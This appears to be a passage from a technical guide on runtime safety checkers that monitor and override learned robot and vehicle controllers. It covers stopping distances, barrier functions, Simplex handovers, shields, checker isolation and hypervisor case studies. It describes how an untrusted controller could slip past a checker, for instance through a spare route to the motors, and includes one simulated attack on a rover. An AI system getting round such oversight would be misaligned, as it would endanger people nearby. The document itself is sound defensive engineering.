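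The formula has no separate terms for the robot's own travel. The rules for robots that slow down as people approach, known as speed and separation monitoring, used to be in a separate specification. IBF Solutions reports that they are now part of ISO 10218-2, the robot-cell standard. ISO's contents list shows that the 2025 edition of that standard has a clause on minimum distances, and the builder should check the 1.1 m against it before relying on that figure. For mobile robots, BSI's *Safety of machinery* notes that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a calculation for cases where a person's direction of approach is unknown.

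The standard's speeds describe ordinary movement, not running, jumping or falling, according to CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, a summary of the previous edition. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover 2.0 m while the arm stopped, and the separation would have to be 2.3 m. A builder who expects people to run near the arm needs this larger separation or a fence.

### A vehicle that must stop before an obstacle

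A vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 3 m/s². Before permitting it, the checker calculates what would happen if the vehicle accelerated for one 0.1 s cycle, stayed at constant speed for the 0.4 s the fallback takes to act, and then braked at 6 m/s².

- **Accelerating:** 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.5 m, ending at 15.3 m/s.
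- **Waiting:** 15.3 × 0.4 = 6.1 m.
- **Braking:** 15.3² ÷ (2 × 6) = 19.5 m.

The vehicle needs 27.1 m of clear road. If a wet surface halves the braking to 3 m/s², the last distance doubles and the total rises to 46.7 m. For any speed *v*, commanded acceleration *a*, cycle *T*, delay *τ* and braking strength *b*, the distance is

*d* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + *v*<sub>1</sub>*τ* + *v*<sub>1</sub>² / 2*b*, where *v*<sub>1</sub> = *v* + *aT*

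*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule, without the delay, to a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track.

The checker has to test the state the vehicle would be in at the end of the cycle, not just its present state. With 26 m of clear road, the vehicle could still stop if the fallback took over now, because it would need 24.8 m. But if it accelerated for one more cycle, it would then need 1.1 m more than it had left and would hit the obstacle at about 3.7 m/s.

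The safety cage can also allow actions between full acceleration and an emergency stop. With 26.5 m of clear road, it would block acceleration at 3 m/s² but could let the vehicle hold its speed, which needs 26.25 m. The rule that Hunt and colleagues prove safe works this way, testing whatever acceleration the learned controller outputs.

The proof by Fulton and Platzer adds an unknown disturbance, with a fixed maximum, that increases the car's acceleration and reduces its braking. A 5% downhill slope, for example, changes each by about 0.5 m/s². If the car is on that slope throughout, the 27.1 m becomes 29.7 m.

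### What other road users may do

The vehicle calculation assumed a stationary obstacle. The vehicle takes about three seconds to stop, and in that time a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost five metres. A cage that allowed for every pedestrian within five metres of the lane stepping out at the worst moment would bring a city car almost to a standstill.

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which deals with this by setting out what can reasonably be expected of other road users. It turns driving customs into formulas, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where the view is blocked. Right of way is treated as something other drivers give, so a car must not take it when another driver plainly isn't yielding. The aim is for the car never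 to cause a crash, though it may still be in one that someone else causes.

Its rule for following another car has the same structure as the calculation above, but gives credit for the distance the car in front needs to stop. If the rear car travels at *v*<sub>r</sub>, may accelerate at *a* throughout a response time *ρ*, and then brakes at no less than *b*<sub>r</sub>, while the front car travels at *v*<sub>f</sub> and brakes at no more than *b*<sub>f</sub>, the smallest safe gap is

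*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / 2*b*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*b*<sub>f</sub>

or zero if the result is negative. With both cars at 15 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front, the gap is 16.5 m. If the front car can in fact brake at 10 m/s², the gap should have been 19.3 m. If it runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs 30.6 m.

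The 8 m/s² figure is therefore partly a judgement about how much risk a road user should accept from others. A larger value protects against more drivers but leaves a gap that other cars will fill. The assumed speed of a pedestrian involves a similar judgement. The induction works whichever values are chosen, but it protects people only while others stay within those values.

### When hand calculation fails

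The arm and the vehicle moved in straight lines. When a robot steers, balances or swings several joints at once, no short formula gives the recoverable states. The builder needs a computer to find them or to prove that a proposed set is correct. Several methods exist, and builders often combine them.

**Reachability analysis** calculates every state a robot can reach from a given set of starting states, under every disturbance the builder allows for. To find *R*, the computer divides the possible states into small cells and calculates where the robot could go from each one under the fallback controller. If every path from a cell avoids harm and ends in a safe state, the cell belongs to *R*. If not, the computer splits the cell and tests the pieces.

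The computer cannot store the exact shape of these sets, so it encloses them in simpler ones. An upright box around a rotated, curved set has corners that lie outside the set, and the computer has to include those corners in the next step. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. The error is on the safe side, because the computer overestimates where the robot might go and therefore underestimates *R*. But it can grow until the analysis rejects states from which the robot could easily have recovered.

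Each additional quantity needed to describe the robot also multiplies the computation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, show that the number of points in a simple checking grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, one for each quantity. At 100 points per dimension, a robot described by two quantities needs 10,000 points, and a six-jointed arm, described by the angle and speed of each joint, needs 10<sup>24</sup>.

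**Barrier functions** avoid following every path. The builder looks for a function *h* that gives each state a number, positive or zero in the permitted region and negative in every unsafe state. The robot stays in the region if its commands always satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. Far inside the region *h* is large, and the inequality lets it fall quickly. At the edge *h* is zero, so it may not fall at all, and the robot cannot cross.

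For a vehicle at distance *g* from an obstacle, with speed *v* and braking strength *b*, a natural choice is *h* = *g* − *v*²/2*b*, the distance left over after an immediate stop. Its rate of change is −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), where *a* is the commanded acceleration. If *α*(*h*) is simply *h* per second, the inequality becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(*h*/*v* − 1)

At 15 m/s with brakes of 6 m/s², the vehicle may hold its speed until the obstacle is 33.75 m away. At 26.25 m it has to brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 18.75 m it has to brake fully. The limit tightens gradually, so the ride is smoother than with a sudden emergency stop, but the vehicle starts to slow earlier than it needs to. This version ignores the delay and the checking cycle, which a real cage would have to account for.

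For complicated robots, *h* is hard to find. Researchers now often train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, but proving that the network satisfies the inequality everywhere runs into the exponential growth again. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the inequality while the robot runs, and only in the region the robot could soon enter. Their monitor looks ahead by the robot's stopping time plus two observation intervals, and must finish each check within one interval. They prove by induction that the monitor then warns before the robot enters any area where the barrier function is wrong. The robot still needs a fallback that works without the barrier function, because a warning means the function may no longer be reliable.

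One way to calculate the envelope starts from the fallback controller's **region of attraction**, the set of states from which the controller is certain to bring the robot to a chosen steady condition, such as driving straight along a path. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that is zero at the steady condition and keeps falling everywhere else in the region. If the function is quadratic, the proven region is an ellipsoid, which is quick to check but often much smaller than the true region. The robot might still hit a wall before settling, so the builder has to keep only the states from which the whole path is harmless.

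**Hybrid-system proofs** cover the software and the physics in a single model, which combines step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. In Fulton and Platzer's example, a car repeatedly chooses to brake or, if there is enough room, to accelerate, and it moves according to differential equations between decisions. The proof covers every sequence of these choices and every disturbance within the stated limits. A program called KeYmaera X checks the proof. According to Platzer, fewer than 2,000 lines of the program's code have to be correct for its proofs to be sound.

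Even a perfect proof applies only to the model. Platzer points out that renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball "car" and proving it again makes no car safer. KeYmaera X can therefore derive two runtime monitors from the proof. The controller monitor checks whether the proof allows a command. The model monitor checks whether the robot's measured motion since the last cycle fits the model's equations. If a car has slowed less than the model allows even under the largest permitted disturbance, this check fails, and the builder knows that the guarantee no longer holds. Fulton and Platzer also describe a learning algorithm that lets the learned controller try any action after this check fails, which may suit a simulator but not a robot near people.

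Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, used formal verification to build a fallback for a one-fifth-scale vehicle. The fallback intervenes only when few actions remain that would keep a collision avoidable. It significantly reduced collisions in demanding simulations. The design rules out collisions when its assumptions hold, so any that remained must have come from violated assumptions or an implementation error.

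### Recalculating the envelope for the context

A fixed envelope has to be safe in the worst conditions the robot may ever meet, so it restricts the robot more than necessary when conditions are better. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to remove some of this unnecessary restriction. Their example is a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. Whether it can recover from a sideways error depends on which way the path bends, because a path that curves away from the robot is harder to rejoin.

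They divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and used reachability analysis to calculate a separate set of recoverable states for each. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback, although only two quantities describe the robot's state: its distance from the path and its heading. While driving, the checker estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during a recovery and permits only states that are recoverable in all of those ranges:

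*R*<sub>now</sub> = the intersection of *R*<sub>k</sub> over every range *k* that may apply

A fixed envelope would have to be the intersection of the sets for all curvatures, so *R*<sub>now</sub> is always at least as large and usually larger. Because the hard calculation is already done, each decision took an average of 0.028 milliseconds and at most 4.13 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond control period.

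The team also gave the robot two fallback controllers, a slower one that can recover from larger errors and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. The checker permits a command if either fallback could recover afterwards. The team tested this by injecting a fault that reversed the main controller's steering.

In the simplest simulation, which used the same equations as the proof, the checker looked one control period ahead. The robot stayed within the 1 m limit in all 4,000 runs, and its largest deviation was 0.98 m. With both fallbacks available, the main controller could stray up to 0.71 m from the path before the checker intervened, compared with 0.60 m and 0.66 m when only one was available.

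The result did not hold under more realistic conditions. In a simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, looking one period ahead let the robot stray by as much as 3.3 m. The real robot strayed by up to 11.4 m.

| How far ahead the checker looked | Largest deviation on the real robot | Within the 1 m limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | No |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 2.31 m | No |
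| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 1.11 m | With either fallback alone, but not with both |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.68 m | Yes, in every configuration |

The induction was correct, and the first simulation confirmed it. But the equations left out slip, motor delay and acceleration limits, so the real robot left the set *R* earlier than the checker predicted. Extending the check to 15 periods ahead made up for this, but Jäger and colleagues found that number by trial, and nobody has proved that it is enough. They suggest adding the missing effects to the equations instead. In a final test, the cage checked 12 periods ahead while a neural network drove the robot along an urban track. The deviation stayed below 0.42 m, with about one brief intervention per run. This result is encouraging, but there were only three runs.

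A context-dependent envelope also assumes that the checker can determine the context. Jäger and colleagues estimated the curvature from nearby points on the path. Using few points made the estimate jumpy and caused false stops, while using many could hide a sharp bend. They used many on the physical robot, so the checker could underestimate sharp bends, where the robot needed the most room.

### A cautious envelope and a useful robot

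The wet road shows the effects of underestimating and overestimating braking. If the builder assumes braking of 3 m/s² at all times, a vehicle with 27.1 m of clear road may travel at only 11 m/s. On a dry road it could safely travel at 15 m/s, so it loses about a quarter of its speed whenever the road is dry. If the builder assumes 6 m/s², the mistake has no effect until the vehicle has to brake hard on a wet road. A vehicle that starts with 27.1 m of clear road then hits the obstacle at 10.8 m/s (39 km/h), which is a serious crash.

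Fulton and Platzer describe a method in which the checker holds several models at once, such as one for a dry road and one for a wet road, and uses measurements taken while driving to rule some out. It permits only actions that are safe under every remaining model, so the robot is cautious at first and becomes freer as models are eliminated. The safety guarantee requires that at least one model on the list fit the actual conditions, so it does not hold on an icy road if no model covers ice.

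Feng and colleagues have the checker estimate the train's braking. It starts with pessimistic bounds on how strongly the train responds to a command, then measures the actual acceleration as the train runs. As the measurements narrow these bounds, the envelope expands. Feng and colleagues also require that new measurements never make a permitted state forbidden, because the train could then be outside the envelope without having moved. The guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy.

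The simplest version assumes that the train's response is unknown but constant. This would be a poor assumption for a car, whose grip can change at the next puddle. The version for a track of unknown slope would suit a car better. It assumes a limit on how quickly the slope can change along the track, so a measurement becomes less informative the further the train has moved since. But a car's grip can drop within a metre where ice begins on a bridge, and a limit loose enough to allow for that would make most earlier measurements useless.

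A builder can also enlarge *R* by improving the fallback, which doesn't require knowledge of the context. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) mathematically designs backup controllers to keep the robot safe over the largest possible region while also meeting a deadline for recovery. Better hardware also enlarges *R*. If the arm in the earlier example could brake in 0.2 s instead of 0.4 s, the separation it needs at full speed would fall from 1.1 m to 0.68 m. With a worker 0.9 m away, the original arm would have to slow to about 0.8 m/s, while the one with better brakes could stay at full speed.

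## Checking and overriding the learned controller

A vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s with 26.5 m of clear road ahead, and its learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 3 m/s². By the earlier calculation, the vehicle would then need 27.1 m to stop, so the checker must block the command. The motors and brakes still need a command for the next tenth of a second, so the builder has to decide in advance where it will come from.

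| Response | What the vehicle does next | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the function down | The drive loses power and spring-loaded brakes close | The robot loses a function it needed |
| Hand over to a trusted controller (Simplex) | The fallback controller makes an emergency stop | The handover is abrupt |
| Replace the command (a filter) | It accelerates at about 0.84 m/s², the most the road allows | Corrections flicker on and off, or the robot gets stuck |
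| Offer only permitted actions (a shield) | The learned controller picks from a list without that acceleration | The robot gets stuck, or the list is empty |

All four responses use the recoverability rule from the previous section. In the pseudocode below, `u` is the learned controller's latest command, and `allowed(state, u)` is true if the rule permits it.

### Shutting the function down

```
each cycle:
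    if u is late or not allowed(state, u):
        tripped = true
    output = OFF if tripped else u
```

Engineers call this a monitor and actuator pair. "Actuator" here means the component that drives the robot, in this case the learned controller, not a motor. The over-speed shutdown that Koopman and Wagner reported works this way, and so does the gate switch on a fenced cell. Once the monitor trips, the function stays off until someone resets it.

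The builder has to trust only the checker, its sensors and the switch that cuts the output, and so has less to verify than in the other arrangements. But a checker that can no longer trip looks the same as one that has had no reason to trip. The robot should therefore test the checker regularly, for instance by sending it a forbidden command at every start-up while the motors are off.

The drawback of shutting down is that the robot loses a function. Shutting down is enough only if the robot is safe without that function at that moment. This is usually true of a robot arm in a work cell, but not of a moving car.

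### Handing over to a trusted controller

```
each cycle:
    if u is late or not allowed(state, u):
        mode = FALLBACK
    else if mode is FALLBACK and settled(state):
        mode = LEARNED
    output = u if mode is LEARNED else fallback(state)
```

This is the Simplex architecture. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1994 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and others, who wanted to try out new controllers on machines that must not fail. The condition `settled` determines when control returns and is stricter than `allowed`.

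The rule works the same way whatever the main controller is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it for controllers built on foundation models, and the main controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system sounded warnings, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to fly the recovery itself, since disconnecting the pilot's controls would not have been enough.

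Simplex therefore requires more trust than a shutdown does. The builder has to verify the fallback controller and the set of states from which it succeeds, as well as the checker and the switch between the two controllers.

The typical fault is an abrupt handover. The learned controller may be halfway through a swerve when the fallback takes over with a very different command, and the jolt can make a vehicle skid or a robot spill its load. Running the fallback in every cycle, even while its output is not in use, helps because it then never starts from stale data. The builder also has to account for the jolt when calculating which states are recoverable.

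A gradual handover looks gentler. The robot could follow a weighted average of the two commands,

*u* = (1 − *σ*) *u*<sub>learned</sub> + *σ* *u*<sub>fallback</sub>

with *σ* rising from 0 to 1 as the robot nears the boundary. But Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other out. If the learned controller steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, their average drives straight into it. Proving a blend safe means analysing every mixture of the two controllers, one of which nobody can predict, so Jäger and colleagues chose a hard switch.

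### How a simple component can bound a complex one

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove the same for a fast one. The fast program runs inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not change, add or delete any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or time runs out, the slow program sorts it. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could do the fast program's job.

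A robot's checker often cannot test a command for correctness in this way, because there may be no single right steering angle to compare it with. Sha's checker tests the command's consequences instead. It rejects any command that might take the machine beyond what the simple controller can stabilise, and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt". The learned controller may still drive badly, but only where the fallback can recover.

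Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, gives a model of why the second component should be simple. The probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing is

*R* = e<sup>−*kCt*/*E*</sup>

where *C* is its logical complexity, *E* the effort spent on developing it and *k* a constant. Suppose that a whole budget spent on one complex program gives a 90% chance of finishing a task without failure. If three teams share the budget, each writes its own version and the majority decides, the chance falls to 82%, because each version is less well developed. If half the budget goes to the complex program and half to a fallback one tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of them works is 99.6%.

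The last figure assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the check catches every failure of the complex one. If it catches only half, the chance drops back to 90%, and the fallback adds almost nothing. The equation is a plausible assumption rather than a measured law, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the checker. Running several copies of the same neural network would be even worse than hiring three teams. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy does not protect against design faults that the copies share.

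Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws based on those of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Sha counts the older laws as simple, even if they were complicated when new, because long use has left few of their states unexamined. He writes that the normal controller should keep the 777 within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

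The 777 example supports keeping a well-understood controller in reserve. It is weaker evidence for the checker, because Sha does not describe a mechanism on the 777 that enforces this region. Much of the older control law's record also comes from a different aircraft, so a builder who reuses a trusted controller on a new robot has to show again that it works there.

### Replacing the command with a permitted one

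```
each cycle:
    output = the permitted command closest to u
    if the search fails or takes too long:
        output = fallback(state)
```

A filter interferes less than a handover. For a single number such as acceleration, it can find the closest permitted command with a comparison or a short calculation. A robot that steers and brakes at once needs an optimisation program, which the builder must also trust. Jäger and colleagues warn that such a program may find no answer when several limits conflict, and that for many robots nobody can guarantee how long it will take. A filter therefore needs a fallback too, which the last two lines of the pseudocode provide for both problems.

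A filter that makes the smallest possible correction now can have to make a large one later. If the vehicle in the opening example accelerates at 0.84 m/s² for one cycle, the filter has to brake at just over 5 m/s² in the next, and the passengers feel a lurch. A filter based on the barrier function from the previous section would have avoided this because it would already have been braking at 2.9 m/s².

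Even a filter with a barrier function can switch rapidly close to the boundary, where small changes in the measured state turn the limit on and off from one cycle to the next. Jäger and colleagues report that this chattering makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuators. Smoothing the measurements reduces the chattering but adds delay, which the envelope has to allow for.

A filter can also leave the robot stuck. Suppose the learned controller is driving the robot toward a goal directly behind a pillar. As the robot nears the pillar, the closest permitted command to "forward" becomes "stop". The controller keeps commanding "forward", so the robot stays where it is, safe but unable to reach the goal. A timer that detects the lack of progress can trigger a new plan or start the safing mission.

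#### Kuutti's graded braking limits

The cage that Kuutti and colleagues built in 2019 filters one number, the pedal command. It uses two measures of risk, the time to collision and the headway, which is the time the rear car needs to cover the gap. Both are necessary because when two cars travel close together at the same speed, only the headway shows the danger.

The team trained its two networks to imitate the built-in driver of a commercial simulator, which aimed to stay two seconds behind the car in front. The training data covered two hours on dry roads, and the front car never braked harder than 2 m/s². In the tests, the road could be slippery, the front car went faster than in training, and about once an hour it braked at 3 to 6 m/s². In the table below, each row for a network covers ten hours of simulated driving.

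| Driver | Crashes | Smallest gap | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's built-in driver | 0 | 10.7 m | 1.05 s |
| Larger network, with cage | 0 | 23.8 m | 1.74 s |
| Weak network, no cage | 6 | 0 m | 0 s |
| Weak network, with cage | 0 | 7.3 m | 0.78 s |
| Weak network retrained, with cage | 0 | 13.1 m | 1.15 s |

The cage kept the weak network from crashing but did not make it a good driver. Even with the cage, the network came closer to the car in front than any other driver that avoided crashing. The cage's 360 interventions lasted 14.4 seconds in total, or 0.04 seconds each, so each was a single control step rather than a separate emergency. If they all fell within the ten or so emergency stops, the cage braked for about a second and a half in each.

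The braking limit ends as soon as the risk falls, and the network regains full control. The team did not measure the danger of rear-end collisions, which any cage that brakes hard may increase.

### Offering only permitted actions

```
before each decision:
    menu = every action a for which allowed(state, a)
    u = the learned controller's choice from menu
    output = u if u is in menu, else fallback(state)
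```

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied this arrangement to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. They also describe a shield that acts after the controller has chosen an action and corrects only unsafe choices. The advantage of offering a menu first is that the learned controller can pick the option that best suits its task. For example, a filter on the accelerator can only reduce the acceleration, whereas a controller with a menu might change lanes. The last line of the pseudocode is necessary because the builder cannot trust the learned controller to keep to the menu.

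Alshiekh and colleagues compute the list of allowed actions in advance by treating safety as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The computer searches for states from which the robot can avoid harm whatever the surroundings do, and removes every action that might lead out of them. A car heading for a cliff must therefore slow down while it still has room to stop.

The builder has to trust the model of the surroundings used in this search. The model may be coarse, but it must include everything that can happen in the real surroundings. If a real pedestrian can move in a way that no modelled pedestrian can, the menu of allowed actions may contain a harmful one. The menu may also be empty if the robot reaches a state the model ruled out.

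Shields have worked well in small worlds with a limited number of actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) survey the field in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* and cite a project in which researchers wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games. The project's shields produced the safest game-playing agents at the time.

Shielding is harder for robots because storing the safe actions for every state takes too much computation and memory when the surroundings are large, and is impossible when they are partly unknown. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that computes the safe actions while the robot runs, but with no guarantee on how long this takes, so it suits a robot that can safely stand still and wait but not a car in traffic. Some shields block an action only when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, which gives the robot more freedom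 but no longer strictly guarantees safety.

A learned controller can train behind a shield that blocks harmful actions while it experiments. If the shield is later removed, the controller may well choose those actions, because it has never experienced their results.

### Handing control back

A robot that never returned to its learned controller would do little useful work, but returning too early can put it back in danger. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the backup in control until a stated release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the machine is back in a safe state. The switching rule in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses no memory of earlier cycles. In each cycle, it passes the main controller's command if the predicted next state is safe and otherwise substitutes the backup's.

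Without a margin, the robot may switch to and fro at the boundary. The learned controller pushes it out, the fallback pulls it back by a hair, and the learned controller pushes it out again. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it away. Jäger and colleagues measure how far the robot is from its steady condition with an energy-like function *V*. They return control only when

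*V* ≤ *αc*, with *α* between 0 and 1

where *c* marks the edge of a region in which the fallback is certain to settle the robot. This region is smaller than the full set of recoverable states, so the robot has room to stray again before the checker has to intervene.

In their pseudocode, the learned controller's first command after it regains control goes to the motors unchecked. The margin will probably absorb one bad command, but checking it takes almost no extra work. The Simplex pseudocode above returns control only if the current command is permitted.

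Hysteresis does not fix a persistent fault. A learned controller with reversed steering, a fault that Jäger and colleagues injected, will leave the path again each time it regains control. The robot may stay safe, but every takeover depends again on the fallback and the assumptions behind it. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a safety mechanism of this kind does not replace confidence in the main controller. The builder should therefore limit the number of takeovers in a given time and keep the fallback in control once the robot exceeds that limit.

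The release condition should also depend on what caused the takeover. After a single bad command, it may be enough that the robot has settled and the learned controller's next few commands all pass the checker, which can test them without carrying them out. After a software crash or a suspected intrusion, someone should find the cause before the learned controller regains control. After possible contact with a person, the robot should not move until a human has checked the situation, a condition that Cruise's taxi lacked.

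### Isolating the checker

None of these arrangements protects anyone if the learned controller can interfere with the checker. The interference need not be deliberate. A neural network that takes up all the traffic to and from a computer's memory can make a checker on the same machine miss its deadline, and a crash of the shared operating system stops both. Sha lists three properties to verify:

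- **Protection:** faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two.
- **Timeliness:** the simple component always runs when it has to.
- **Fault tolerance:** the simple component works correctly despite every fault that the builder has allowed for.

Running the checker on a separate computer is the easiest arrangement to defend, but it adds size, weight and power consumption. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into several virtual machines, can instead reserve processors, memory and devices for the checker and the learned controller. But the builder then has to trust the hypervisor, and the two still share a chip and a power supply, so a fault in either could disable both (a common-cause failure). The builder can also turn the checker's logic into a circuit, which keeps working when an operating system crashes. Bak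 (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, used automated verification to help develop the decision logic for an industrial machine and generated a hardware design from it.

The checker should also run on its own fixed schedule. If it ran only when a command arrived, it would stop checking whenever the learned controller stopped sending commands. It should treat a late command as a forbidden one. It should receive its sensor data directly, because the learned controller's side of the system could delay or alter any data that passed through it.

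The checker must also have final control over the actuators, so the builder should connect the motors only to the checker. If the learned controller has another route to the motors, even one meant for maintenance, it can bypass the checker. The motor drives should stop if they don't receive a regular signal from the checker. A robot that has to keep moving to be safe instead needs the second channel described in the next section.

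### A pendulum and a rover behind a hypervisor

Nesti and colleagues described two machines built this way in a September 2025 preprint, followed by a journal version in 2026. In both, a hypervisor called CLARE splits a single chip into two sides. The "rich" side runs the neural network under Linux. The "safe" side runs the checker and the fallback, and only it can drive the motors.

#### The pendulum

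The first machine is a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. A motor has to keep turning the arm to hold the pole upright, and a late or wrong command can quickly topple the pole. The network, with 128 neurons in its hidden layer, learned the task in simulation. The fallback is a standard linear controller.

The machine's state *x* consists of four numbers, the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole. At each check, the safe side calculates an instability index *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px*, where the matrix *P* describes an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback can recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control when the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the fallback brings the pendulum about two thirds of the way back from the boundary before handing back control.

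The checker runs every 2 milliseconds on the safe side's only processor core, where it has priority over the control and logging tasks. It also checks that the network has sent a fresh command. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip from the safe side to the network, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest only just fit within the 4-millisecond control period. If a command came too late, the checker could switch to the fallback instead of waiting.

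In the run that Nesti and colleagues show, someone pushes the pendulum and the network drives it towards instability. The checker switches to the fallback, which steadies the pole, and the network then takes over again.

The checker tests the present state, not the state that the next command would produce. The team acknowledges that a single bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. They left out a prediction step because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid is a cautious estimate, and they report that the problem never occurred. But calculating the index took less than half a microsecond, so there was probably time for a simple one-step prediction, and a builder whose robot can hurt someone should include one.

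#### The rover

The second machine is a small wheeled rover that drives a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. Ten times a second, a laser scanner measures the distance straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. The network and the checker both use these three distances. A camera on the rich side is used only to read a printed code that marks the end of the course.

The checker combines a filter with a shutdown. It limits the rover to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and to 1 m/s in a closer zone. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a human has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The team tuned the distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They tested the front zone by commanding the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time.

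When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the checker triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. To simulate an attack, the team then doubled every command from the network, raising the maximum commanded speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved along the corridor, and the checker repeatedly slowed it near the walls, but the rover finished the course without a collision or a safety stop.

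This simulated attack tested the speed limits but not the isolation, because the attacker changed the network's output, which the design already treats as untrustworthy, and did not try to break through the hypervisor. Nesti and colleagues report individual runs but no failure rate. Three of the seven researchers hold equity in Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor, although they are open about how much work the hypervisor added.

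The rover needed more trusted software than the pendulum. The pendulum's safe side used one core and a small real-time operating system, while the rover's used two cores, a reduced version of Linux, the robot software framework ROS 2 and the manufacturers' drivers for the scanner and motors. The team reports that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. A simple checking rule is easy to verify, but the software that supplies its data and acts on the result can be much larger than the rule.

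The zones at the rover's sides have another weakness. The team made them smaller than braking from full speed requires, because larger zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They argue that the smaller zones are sufficient because the network cannot command more than 1 m/s. The cage therefore depends on the learned controller's speed limit, which the simulated attack removed. The rover hit nothing, but the argument for its safety at the sides no longer applied. It would apply again if the checker enforced a fixed limit of 1 m/s throughout the corridor.

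## Designing the safing mission

To stop a car on a motorway, the fallback needs a planner that chooses a path based on the traffic and the edge of the road. In a Simplex design, nothing checks the fallback's commands, so the builder would have to prove the planner correct, and software that searches for paths through traffic is very hard to verify.

*Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a Carnegie Mellon University patent, avoids that proof by giving the fallback its own checker.

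### Two planners and a selector

The vehicle runs two planners all the time. The primary planner plans the journey. It can be a learned controller or, as in the patent's example, a randomised planner. The safing planner plans only how to stop. Each planner sends its plan to its own safety gate, a checker that passes on a safe plan and sends nothing if the plan is unsafe. A selector then follows three rules:

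1. If a plan arrives from the primary gate, carry it out.
2. If a plan arrives only from the safing gate, carry that out.
3. If no plan arrives, trigger the motion stop.

The motion stop is a crude mechanism that needs no plan. On a car it cuts the throttle and applies the brakes, and on an aircraft it might release a parachute.

| Component | What it may do when it fails | Rigour of development |
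|---|---|---|
| Either planner | Anything, even act maliciously | Low |
| Either safety gate | Fall silent | High |
| Selector | Fall silent, if its silence triggers the motion stop | High |
| Motion stop | Nothing: it has to work | High |

The gates can be simpler than the planners because checking a path is easier than finding one. A planner searches a vast number of possible paths for a good one. A gate moves a model of the vehicle along a single path on a map divided into small squares, and rejects the path if the vehicle would enter an occupied square. If the vehicle covers 160 squares and the gate checks every half metre, a 30-metre path takes about 10,000 look-ups, regardless of how the planner found it.

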